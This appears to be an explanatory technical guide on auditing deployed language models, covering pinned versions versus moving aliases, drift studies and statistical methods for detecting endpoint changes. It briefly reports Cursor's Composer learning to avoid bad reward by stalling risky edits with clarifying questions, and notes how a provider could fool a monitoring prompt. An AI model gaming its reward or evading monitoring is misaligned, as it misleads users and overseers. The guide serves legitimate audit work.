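# Auditing a deployed AI model: telling weight changes in use from pinned versions and changing endpoints

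## What can change when a deployed model behaves differently

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer piece by piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models, run them on their own servers and sell access over the internet to customers, who build products with them. To audit a model's behavior, an auditor gives it a fixed set of questions or tasks, records the outputs and judges them on criteria such as accuracy or willingness to help with something dangerous. The result describes how the model behaved in the week of the audit.

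Suppose a model behaves differently some months after an audit. It may have learned from the people using it. The company may have put another model behind the same name. Or the model may be the same, but the software that runs it, the instructions it gets, or a file of notes it has built up about its user may have changed. How much of the old audit still applies depends on which of these happened, and it is rarely possible to tell from the outputs alone.

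### How a request becomes an answer

A model stores what it learned in training in its *weights*, or parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. The model processes text in *tokens*, chunks about as long as a short word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, then the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Running a model this way is called *inference*. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so an unchanged model can give two different answers to the same question.

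Inference normally reads a model's weights without changing any of those numbers, even in a chat that lasts for hours. To change them, somebody has to run training again, or *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on a finished model.

Customers of a hosted model have no direct access to its weights and instead send requests to an *endpoint*, which is a network address plus a model name. The provider runs each request on a *snapshot*, a fixed set of weights released under its own identifier. A *pinned version* is an identifier that the provider promises will always lead to the same snapshot. An *alias* is a name without that promise, so the provider may point it to a different snapshot at any time. *Resolution* is the step that maps the requested name to a snapshot.

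The *serving system* is everything the provider runs around the weights: routers that direct requests, the numerical code and hardware that do the arithmetic, the sampling step that picks tokens, safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, and any prompt the provider adds. Many products also keep *retained state*, meaning memory, instructions, files or skills that the product carries over between sessions and includes in the model's input.

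All of this fits in one line:

y ~ p(y | x; W, S, C, M)

The output y is a random draw from a probability distribution. That distribution depends on the input x and on four other things: the weights W, the serving system S, the instructions C that the customer or user has set ("you are a pharmacist's assistant, answer in French") and the retained memory M. Retained state, in these terms, is M plus whatever part of C persists from one session to the next. W needs a line of its own, because the customer asks for a name and gets weights:

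W = r(n, t, q)

Here r is resolution, n is the requested name, t is the time, and q is the whole request, including the account that sends it and the conversation so far.

The boundary between S and C depends on which endpoint is being audited. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. From March 26, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. An auditor would have found no change in W at either Claude Code or Anthropic's API (the interface that other companies' programs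 use). An auditor of Claude Code would class all three changes under S. For someone auditing the same models through the API, the endpoint had not changed and Claude Code was just sending it different requests, so the same changes fall under x and C.

### Pinned, mutable, changed by use

A name n is pinned if r(n, t, q) gives the same snapshot for every time t in the name's lifetime and for every request q. It is mutable if there are two times, or two requests, for which r gives different weights. Every name is one or the other. (A "pinned version" in the sense above is a provider's promise that the name is pinned. Whether the promise holds is a factual matter.)

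OpenAI openly changes the model behind the name chat-latest. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives its release date as May 28, 2026 and lists updates to the underlying snapshot on June 24, August 6 and October 7. An auditor who used that name in early June and again in late October would have tested different weights.

Resolution can also vary from one request to the next. Several of Anthropic's models come with classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a fallback that API customers can opt in to. If a classifier declines a request to Claude Fable 5, another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the response names the model that answered. In Anthropic's own apps, this switching is on by default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The checks there cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude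 switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. M can therefore affect W. For example, a saved note that the user has forgotten may cause a harmless question to go to a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes evaluators of Claude Fable 5 who worked in Claude Code and had to search its logs to find the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered instead.

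*In-operation parameter change* means that the model's weights, W, depend causally on the system's own use after deployment. The test is whether the weights now served under that model's name would be different if users had typed different things or reacted differently to the answers, with everything else held fixed.

The coding model Composer, from the software company Cursor, passes this test. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals, computes an adjustment to all the model's weights, and runs the result through its test suites. If it finds no significant regression, it puts the new version into service. At one stage Composer learned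 an unwanted habit of putting off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it could not get a bad reward for code it had not written. The share of edits fell until the developers changed the reward. An audit of an earlier version could not have recorded a habit the model learned later.

The definition of in-operation change specifies "the numbers in W" to exclude cases where use only affects which set of weights answers. For example, under Anthropic's API fallback, once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it that also include the fallback option go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Neither model's weights have changed, but which weights answer now depends on what the user did earlier, so a looser definition ("W depends on use") would count this as in-operation change.

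GPT-5 at its launch is a harder case. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals from use, such as when users switched models by hand. The system did learn from its users, but the learning happened in the router, which belongs to S, and could continue while both answering models stayed frozen.

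Whether a model name is pinned and whether the model learns from use are separate questions. If use changes the weights served under a name, the name isn't pinned, because a snapshot is one fixed set of weights. But an unpinned name doesn't imply learning from use, since a provider can move an alias every month to snapshots that the alias's users had no influence on. Pinning fixes only the weights, W. The router may still learn and the memory may accumulate entries, so the product may act quite differently in its tenth week than in its first. Experiments on agents with memory, discussed later, measure this difference.

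| Case | What differs | Did use cause it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | Nothing but the random draw | No | The same question, sent twice to the same snapshot, gets two answers |
| In-operation parameter change | The numbers in W | Yes | Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions and deploys the result |
| Moved alias | r, over time | Not necessarily | OpenAI points chat-latest to a new snapshot |
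| Resolution by request | r, between requests | Sometimes | Opus 4.8 answers a request that a classifier declined for Fable 5 |
| Altered serving system | S | Usually not | OpenAI fixes a bug in how GPT-6 Sol receives images |
| Serving system that learns | S | Yes | GPT-5's router adjusts to users who switch models by hand |
| New instructions | C | No | A shop rewrites the system prompt of its customer-service assistant |
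| Accumulated memory | M | Yes | An assistant saves a note that its user is vegetarian, and its recipes change |

The image bug shows how much a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in image encoding that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures, kept the names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The description points to S. If an auditor had tested the models on images on September 23, the results would have been out of date two days later, with no new model name to indicate the change.

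### Drift is an observation

People tend to call a change in a model's answers *drift*. In the notation above, drift means that the distribution of y for some fixed input x differs between two times. Drift describes only the output, and a change in any of W, S, C or M can cause it, as can several small changes together. Two changes can also cancel out on the inputs the auditor tests, so finding no drift doesn't prove that nothing changed.

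*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that samples an endpoint's answers to the same prompts every few hours and raises a flag when their distribution shifts. In December 2025 it flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail. Parasail told the researchers that the cause was a change of hardware provider after a machine failed. Without that information, a replaced model would have explained the shift in answers just as well.

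Even the provider can struggle to identify the cause. Anthropic began investigating the Claude Code complaints in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems either. The three changes had affected different portions of traffic on different dates, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a wider set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

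### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known measurement of drift comes from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which ran the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. OpenAI offered these versions side by side as separately dated snapshots, so the paper compared one W with another W already known to be different. The comparison can't show that GPT-4 was learning from its users, or that any snapshot changed after its release. A customer using an alias would have seen the difference as drift when OpenAI moved the alias from the older snapshot to the newer one.

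In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and VentureBeat and others reported these figures. All the numbers in that test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and ran the test on 500 composite numbers. In their interpretation, the March version almost always answered "prime", the June version almost always answered "composite", and neither actually worked through the divisions. Because the original test included only primes, the change in default answer looked like a collapse in ability.

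The arithmetic is short. Let π be the share of primes in the test, a the rate at which the model calls a prime "prime", and b the rate at which it calls a composite "composite". Then

accuracy = πa + (1 − π)b

When π = 1, the second term is zero, so the score doesn't depend on b. A model that answers "composite" to everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0% on a test of only primes and 50% on a balanced test. The revised version of the paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. On this test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, which would give a score of about 50%.

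The 84.0% fits the critics' account less well, because always giving the same answer can't produce that score on a balanced test. If the March snapshot did as well on primes as in the first version, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately chosen hard composites, with no factor below 30. The March snapshot may therefore have recognised easy composites and guessed on the rest, which would explain both results. The June snapshot did not show even this modest ability.

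The critics' main point was that the June snapshot might not have lost the capability. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, while behaviour is what it does under the prompt it got. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it, and a low score on one wording doesn't show whether the capability is suppressed or gone. The paper's results suggest suppression. Its prompt asked the models to think step by step, and the June GPT-4 tended to skip the steps and just answer. On a related task, counting "happy" numbers (those that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits), GPT-4's accuracy with the step-by-step request fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without the request, it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The benefit of the request therefore shrank from 56.6 percentage points to 3.2.

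The programming test supports the same conclusion. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks that the judging software could not execute. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March answers, so the newer snapshot wrote better code despite its much lower original score. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American that it is very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

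The study also measured how often answers changed by chance, which much of the debate about it overlooked. On a survey of opinion questions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June snapshots. Two runs of the March snapshot differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June snapshot differed on 7.0%. These repeat runs are needed to estimate how much of the 27% came from the new weights.

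Narayanan and Kapoor granted that the distinction between capability and behaviour was of limited comfort to anyone who had built on the March snapshot. If a program passed the model's code straight to an interpreter, the formatting marks around the code would have broken it on the move to June, however good the code was.

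## Establish what the model name refers to

When a deployed model no longer behaves as it did in the audit, the auditor should first check whether its name still refers to the same snapshot. In the notation above, that means comparing r(n, t, q) on the day of the audit with r(n, t, q) today. The comparison takes a few requests and some reading, and may make a statistical test unnecessary.

### What to record

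For every round of testing, the auditor should write down:

1. The model name in the request that reaches the provider.
2. The model name in the response, with any other metadata that comes back.
3. The date and time, including the time zone.
4. The company that runs the endpoint, the region, and the account that sends the requests.
5. The provider's written rule for that name, saved as a dated copy.

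The name in the request can differ from the name in a product's settings, because the product may have its own aliases. Claude Code, for example, accepts the alias "best", which Anthropic says selects the model behind another alias, "fable", for users with access to Fable, and the model behind "opus" for everyone else. Two engineers with identical settings can therefore be using different models. The auditor needs the request itself, which a logging proxy can capture.

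The dated copy matters because providers change how they define their aliases. In June 2026, OpenAI said chat-latest pointed to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT. On August 6, it said the same alias pointed to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. Someone who read only the August description could be wrong about what the alias meant in June.

If the requested name is an alias, the next step is to resolve it through the part of the provider's API that describes available models. Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents a request that takes an alias and returns the full model ID. Given claude-haiku-4-5, it should return claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, the ID that Anthropic's *Models overview* lists beside that alias. The response also includes a creation date, which is the model's release date or, if that is unknown, a placeholder. This date doesn't show when the alias was last pointed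 to a different model.

The lookup shows only what the alias points to now, so an auditor who didn't run it in February can't use it in October to learn what the alias pointed to in February. Because the lookup takes almost no effort, it is worth running at the start and end of every test session.

### Which names stay fixed

The form of a model name is not a reliable guide to whether the name can later refer to a different version. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, OpenAI's changelog, and documentation from Google, OpenRouter and Microsoft. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many model providers. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

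| Provider | Names for one snapshot or version | Names that can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated IDs, and dateless IDs from the 4.6 generation on, such as claude-sonnet-4-6 | Short names of earlier models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5 |
| OpenAI | Dated names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | chat-latest; also gpt-5.6, which OpenAI routed to gpt-5.6-sol at its release on July 9, 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | Stable names, such as gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-flash-latest, with two weeks' notice by email |
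| OpenRouter | Concrete names, such as anthropic/claude-opus-4.8 | ~anthropic/claude-opus-latest, at any time |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Deployments that opt out of automatic upgrades | Deployments with automatic upgrades, with at least two weeks' notice of a new default |

Providers differ in how firmly they promise that a model name will keep referring to the same model. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. Google writes that its stable models "usually don't change", which leaves room for exceptions, so an auditor who relies on a stable name should quote the word "usually" in the report. Google says its latest alias gets "hot-swapped" with every new release of the model variation.

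A version number in a name doesn't fix the weights either. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on March 3, 2026, and pointed it to a newer model on March 16. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, Google listed gemini-2.5-pro in March 2026 as both an automatically updated alias and the stable version it pointed to. Customers could avoid the gemini-2.0-flash alias by requesting gemini-2.0-flash-001, but the stable version of gemini-2.5-pro had no separate name they could request.

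OpenRouter's aliases can change the request as well as the model. If a customer has switched reasoning off and the alias moves to a model that requires it, OpenRouter switches reasoning on at the lowest level the model supports. If the customer had requested that model by its concrete name, OpenRouter would have returned an error. Comparing answers from before and after such a move therefore mixes the effect of new weights with the effect of a new setting.

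On Azure, an application calls a *deployment*, which the customer sets up with one of three upgrade policies. Depending on the policy, the deployment upgrades when Microsoft chooses a new default version, upgrades when its current version retires, or keeps its version and stops working when that version retires. The auditor should record the policy and the current version, which is listed in the deployment's details and available through Azure's API. The policy offers little protection for preview models, because Microsoft upgrades all their deployments to a later preview or a stable version.

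Azure also shows why the region belongs in the record. In the commercial cloud, if the new version hasn't reached a customer's region by the scheduled upgrade, Microsoft engineers install it there and the upgrade goes ahead. In Azure Government, the separate cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft leaves the deployment alone if the region lacks the new version. Upgrades there also go region by region, so two offices with the same settings may get different versions for a while. An upgrade can also move a deployment to another model line. When version 2024-05-13 of gpt-4o retired on March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments there to gpt-4.1 wherever a matching offering existed. Customers with reserved capacity had to migrate manually.

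Amazon's cloud has two routes to Claude, and "Claude on AWS" could mean either. Bedrock, Amazon's own model service, uses IDs such as anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6. Models that Amazon serves across several regions need a prefix in the ID, as in global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2, and the auditor should keep the prefix because it affects where the request can go. The other route, Claude Platform on AWS, uses the same IDs as Anthropic's API and follows Anthropic's retirement dates instead of Bedrock's. In an older edition of its model list, Anthropic promised that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform, but the newer IDs have no date to match.

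If a model's weights are public, the auditor can come much closer to pinning the exact version. On Hugging Face, the main public site for such files, every model has a version history. The auditor can download from a branch, such as "main", which works like an alias because the publisher may update it. The auditor can also download from a commit, which identifies one exact state of the files, like a snapshot ID. The commit fixes what the auditor downloads, but showing that a company's endpoint runs those files takes further evidence, such as hashes of the weights.

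### The belief that Anthropic had ended pinning

In spring 2026, a claim that Anthropic's customers could no longer choose a fixed model version spread from a Hacker News post titled "Tell HN: Anthropic no longer allows you to fix to specific model version". Sharma's *Anthropic Drops Model Version Pinning* repeated it as a change of policy, although the post had attracted only 13 points and one comment. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 upgrade frustrates users with reduced capability*, a summary written by a language model, combined the claim with complaints about Sonnet 4.6. On May 5, MindTickleBytes' *Yesterday's AI vs. Today's AI?* (2026), a blog post credited to an "AI Reporter", compared Anthropic's model names to a chef's special that changes with the day's ingredients, and included a fact-check box that marked all 14 claims as passed.

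Anthropic's documentation contradicts the claim. According to the company, each dateless ID is the full ID of one fixed snapshot, and an updated model gets a new ID. It calls the idea that dateless IDs lead to the newest version "a common misconception". Older models' dated IDs hadn't disappeared either, and in May 2026 Anthropic's overview still listed claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as available.

The articles that repeated the claim add little support to it. Sharma's example of a lost version, "claude-3-5-sonnet-202310", matches neither of the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshots in Anthropic's older list, which date from June and October 2024. MindTickleBytes cites a bug report in which people who asked for Sonnet 4.6 got Sonnet 4.5, but the report was about Claude Code's subagents (helper sessions it starts) running through Vertex AI or Bedrock. That looks like a fault in how Claude Code chose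 a model name, and it gives no reason to think the snapshot behind claude-sonnet-4-6 had changed.

It is easy to mistake claude-sonnet-4-6 for a moving alias. The name is a snapshot ID, but it has the same form as claude-sonnet-4-5, which is an alias. Anthropic's overview table also listed the Sonnet 4.6 ID in its "Claude API alias" column. Anthropic had previously offered aliases that did move, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-latest, which it usually moved within a week of a new release, so a developer who knew the older names had good reason to expect that a name without a date would move.

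The documentation lets an auditor write "Anthropic states that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot," but the auditor needs more evidence to write that the weights have stayed the same. Anthropic also warns that the infrastructure around fixed weights may change.

### What the returned fields prove

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* defines the "model" field of a response as the model used for the completion. This name is the provider's statement about which model answered. The provider's software attaches it to the response without computing it from the weights, so a misconfigured router could attach the wrong name.

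If the response names a different model from the one the auditor requested, that is strong evidence that a different model was used, since a provider has little reason to report a substitution that didn't happen. An auditor can detect an openly reported fallback this way. Matching names are much weaker evidence that the requested model was used, and if the response only repeats a requested alias, the auditor learns nothing about the snapshot. OpenRouter returns the concrete model for its "latest" aliases, so it's easy to see in a log when an alias has moved. But OpenRouter often isn't the company running the model, so the auditor is then relying on two companies' records.

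*Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes three failed attempts to identify the model behind the alias. The models interface gave the version as "default", the response repeated the alias, and a direct request for the model's description returned an error. The developer then sent seven prompts to the alias and to two known models, with the sampling temperature at 0 to remove most of the randomness. The alias gave exactly the same text as gemini-2.5-flash on five prompts and as gemini-3-flash-preview on four.

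The developer concluded that the alias led to a third snapshot, but the test can't support that. At least two of the seven prompts got the same text from all three names (5 + 4 − 7 = 2), so those prompts couldn't tell the models apart. More importantly, the developer doesn't report comparing gemini-2.5-flash with itself. Even at temperature 0, the same weights can give different text when the numerical calculations run differently, so five matches out of seven might be normal for a single model. The post is good evidence that the developer couldn't resolve the alias, but it gives little evidence about which model was behind it.

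Error messages occasionally reveal part of how a provider resolves a model name, which normal responses hide. In *gemini-3.5-flash alias intermittently returns 404*, another developer describes sending 25 requests to gemini-3.5-flash, one of Google's stable names, on May 29, 2026. Seventeen failed with a message that an internal model name, gemini-v4p1s-rev24-ajax-sentinel, did not exist, while the other eight got normal answers. The developer inferred that Google was spreading requests over several internal builds, one of which was missing. This is plausible, but the builds could have identical weights and differ only in the software around them. The missing build returned no answers, so its output could not be compared with that of the others.

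### OpenAI's system fingerprint

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced system_fingerprint, a field more informative than a model name, which it returned for a time. It came with a "seed" setting meant to make answers mostly repeatable. OpenAI (2023) described the fingerprint as identifying the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. Only two models supported the seed feature at first, according to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023).

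The fingerprint identified W and part of S together, so a new value meant that something in the combination had changed, but it didn't show whether the weights had. One model name could also have several fingerprints at once. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that three of four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo returned one fingerprint and the fourth returned another. An auditor who had sent one request in each of two months might have mistaken that ordinary variation for an update.

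OpenAI marks both system_fingerprint and seed as deprecated, meaning it plans to retire them. The API reference still lists the fingerprint as an optional field, but its sample response, for gpt-6-astra, doesn't include it. The fingerprint is worth saving where it appears, but a new audit shouldn't depend on it.

### How a retirement date ends a pin

A pinned version lasts only as long as the provider keeps serving it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models and three months for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. For example, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026.

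Two of the retired snapshots are the GPT-4 versions from the 2023 drift study. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314, the March version, on March 26, 2026, and scheduled the shutdown of gpt-4-0613, the June version, for October 23, 2026. Once a snapshot is shut down, nobody can settle a dispute about it by querying it through the ordinary API. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for continued access. Everyone else will have only saved outputs, so auditors have good reason to collect more of them than the audit itself needs.

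On Vertex AI, Google blocks new access to a model one month before its retirement date. An outside auditor who opens an account in that final month may be unable to use the model, even though existing customers still can.

A pinned model's retirement is easy to notice when requests start to fail. A request to a retired model on Vertex AI typically returns a 404 error, and an Azure deployment that has opted out of upgrades also stops with an error. But an Azure deployment set to "upgrade when the current version expires" keeps answering with a different model. Because the service isn't interrupted, the auditor has to put the retirement date in the calendar.

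### A log with a moved alias

Suppose a clinic uses OpenAI's voice model gpt-realtime-mini to book appointments by phone. An auditor plays it 200 recorded calls and counts the correct bookings. The clinic, the returned names and the scores in this log are invented, but the model names, the alias's move and the shutdown are real.

| Date (2026) | Requested name | Returned name | Snapshot, according to OpenAI | Correct bookings |
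|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | gpt-realtime-mini | gpt-realtime-mini | 2025-10-06 | 182 |
| January 20 | gpt-realtime-mini | gpt-realtime-mini | 2025-12-15 | 164 |
| January 20 | gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 | gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 | 2025-10-06 | 181 |
| January 20 | gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15 | gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15 | 2025-12-15 | 166 |
| July 24 | gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 | Error | Shut down on July 23 | – |

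The first two rows have the same requested name and the same returned name, so nothing in the responses reveals the change. The auditor finds it in OpenAI's changelog, which records that the alias moved to the newer snapshot on January 13. An auditor who relied on the date in the snapshot's name would have dated the change 29 days too early, because OpenAI released that snapshot on December 15.

The two extra tests on January 20 check whether the move explains the lower score. The old snapshot books 181 calls correctly, almost the same as on January 8, and the new one scores about the same as the alias. That day, the old snapshot books 17 more calls correctly than the alias, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. This is about 2.5 times the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A fault in the clinic's instructions is also unlikely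 to explain the gap, because all three tests used the same instructions.

The clinic switches to gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 and gets its old results back for about six months. OpenAI announces on April 22 that it will retire the snapshot and shuts it down on July 23. The alias still works, and OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown for January 20, 2027. If the clinic goes back to the alias, the relevant result is the 164 from January 20, because the 182 in the original audit came from a model it can no longer use.

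## Test whether the endpoint has changed since the audit

A model can change while its name, its response fields and the provider's changelog all stay the same. To check for this, the auditor compares the endpoint's current outputs with those from the day of the audit. The earlier outputs serve as the reference, so the auditor doesn't need a trusted copy of the model. This only works if someone saved those outputs on audit day in a form the test can use.

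The comparison is a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. Let P be the distribution of outputs on audit day and Q the distribution now, for the same prompts and settings. The auditor computes a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one found if P = Q. The auditor picks an error rate α in advance, often 1% or 5%, and reports a change if the p-value falls below it. If nothing has changed, a single test raises a false alarm with probability α.

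In the notation above, the auditor keeps x and C fixed and sends requests without saved memory, so a real difference has to come from W or S. The test gives the same alarm for both, so the auditor can report that the endpoint changed between two dates but needs other tests to find out what changed.

### Take the baseline on audit day

The simplest baseline is to rerun the audit every week, but that gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench tested five models on a benchmark four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A score also discards information, since two different models can get the same number of questions right.

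The methods below send very short prompts many times and compare the distributions of the replies. The prompts are unrelated to the audit's subject, but they can still reveal a change because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters weights throughout it, which slightly shifts its output probabilities even on a meaningless prompt.

The auditor should save the exact prompts, settings and raw responses as a baseline, including log probabilities if the endpoint returns them. The baseline should be spread over at least a full day, because the same weights can give slightly different numbers depending on how busy the servers are. If the baseline came from one quiet ten-minute period, normal variation on a busy afternoon could be mistaken for a new model. Comparing one half of the baseline with the other shows how much the endpoint's responses vary when, as far as anyone knows, nothing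 has changed.

### Logprob tracking

Some endpoints return *log probabilities*, or logprobs, along with the text. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a possible next token. A single response may include logprobs for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the one token the software picked and don't depend on that random pick.

In Chauvin and colleagues' method, logprob tracking, the auditor does the following:

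1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and save the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. Repeat N times on audit day and N times later.
2. List every token that appears in any of the responses. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest logprob in that response, because its true value can't be higher than that.
3. Average each token's logprob over the N early responses and over the N later ones.
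4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

As a formula, with n tokens and averages a₁(i) and a₂(i) for token i:

S = (1/n) Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.9, −1.6 and −2.8 on audit day, and −1.0, −1.4 and −3.1 later. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S = 0.2. A *permutation test* checks whether that is more than the endpoint's normal fluctuation would produce. The auditor pools all 2N responses, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of N, and computes S again. If the two dates don't differ, the real split is equivalent to a random one. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

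To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. It makes some by fine-tuning on 1 to 512 example conversations, and others by deleting a fraction of the weights or adding random noise to them. The researchers applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each test compared 10 responses from the original with 10 from a copy.

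The results are AUC scores, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of different models gets a higher test statistic than a randomly chosen pair of identical models. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
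| Model Equality Testing, which compares the text of longer answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap a good deal, so the price difference is the firmer result. Logprob tracking is clearly better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed one in sixteen and Model Equality Testing needed half. The $0.14 pays for one request per hour, so collecting 10 new responses takes ten hours. Collecting 10 every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

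All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only small add-on matrices. On one model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. If a provider used LoRA to update a model from its users' conversations, the change might therefore go undetected for some time. Detection may also be harder on real endpoints than in the benchmark, which mixed test requests with simulated traffic but ran everything on one type of chip. A provider may spread requests over several types.

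They then sent "x" every hour to 189 real endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They had no ground truth, so they used a very strict alarm rule. It compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it, and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected models with public weights.

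| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

OpenAI's count of zero changes is unlikely to be luck. At the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, its endpoints would have had about six, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 0.3%. This is good evidence that those endpoints, including the pinned gpt-4o-2024-08-06, had no large, sudden change in those months. It is weaker evidence against small changes, because the rule ignores them. The rule could also miss a gradual change, because it compares each day only with the day before. If a provider retrained a model slightly every night, S might never reach 1.0. An auditor can avoid this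 problem by comparing each new sample with the audit-day baseline, so that small steps in the same direction add up.

None of the 37 has a confirmed cause. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, so probably only the tokenizer, which converts between text and tokens, had changed.

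A provider that wanted to hide an update could recognise the hourly "x" prompt and answer it with the old model. The auditor can make this harder by choosing a private prompt. The choice barely affects the test, since the longest prompt in the benchmark, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01.

### Border inputs

Of the 710 endpoints that answered Chauvin and colleagues on OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned logprobs. For endpoints that don't return them, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the first token of each answer.

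A *border input* is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's first choice. The method combines such prompts with a very low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of token is. For two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ and a temperature τ, the probability of the first token is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/τ))

If the scores are equal, each token has a probability of 50% at any temperature. If a small update to the weights then raises z₁ by 0.01, p₁ rises to 50.25% at temperature 1, and the auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.01, p₁ rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. At 0.001, a prompt that used to give either of two answers now almost always gives the same one, so the auditor can detect the change with a few requests.

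The paper generalises this with a theorem. Let h be the direction in which the weights move, J the matrix of how strongly each token's score responds to each weight, and Σ the covariance matrix of the random choice among tokens. The detectability of a small change is then the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

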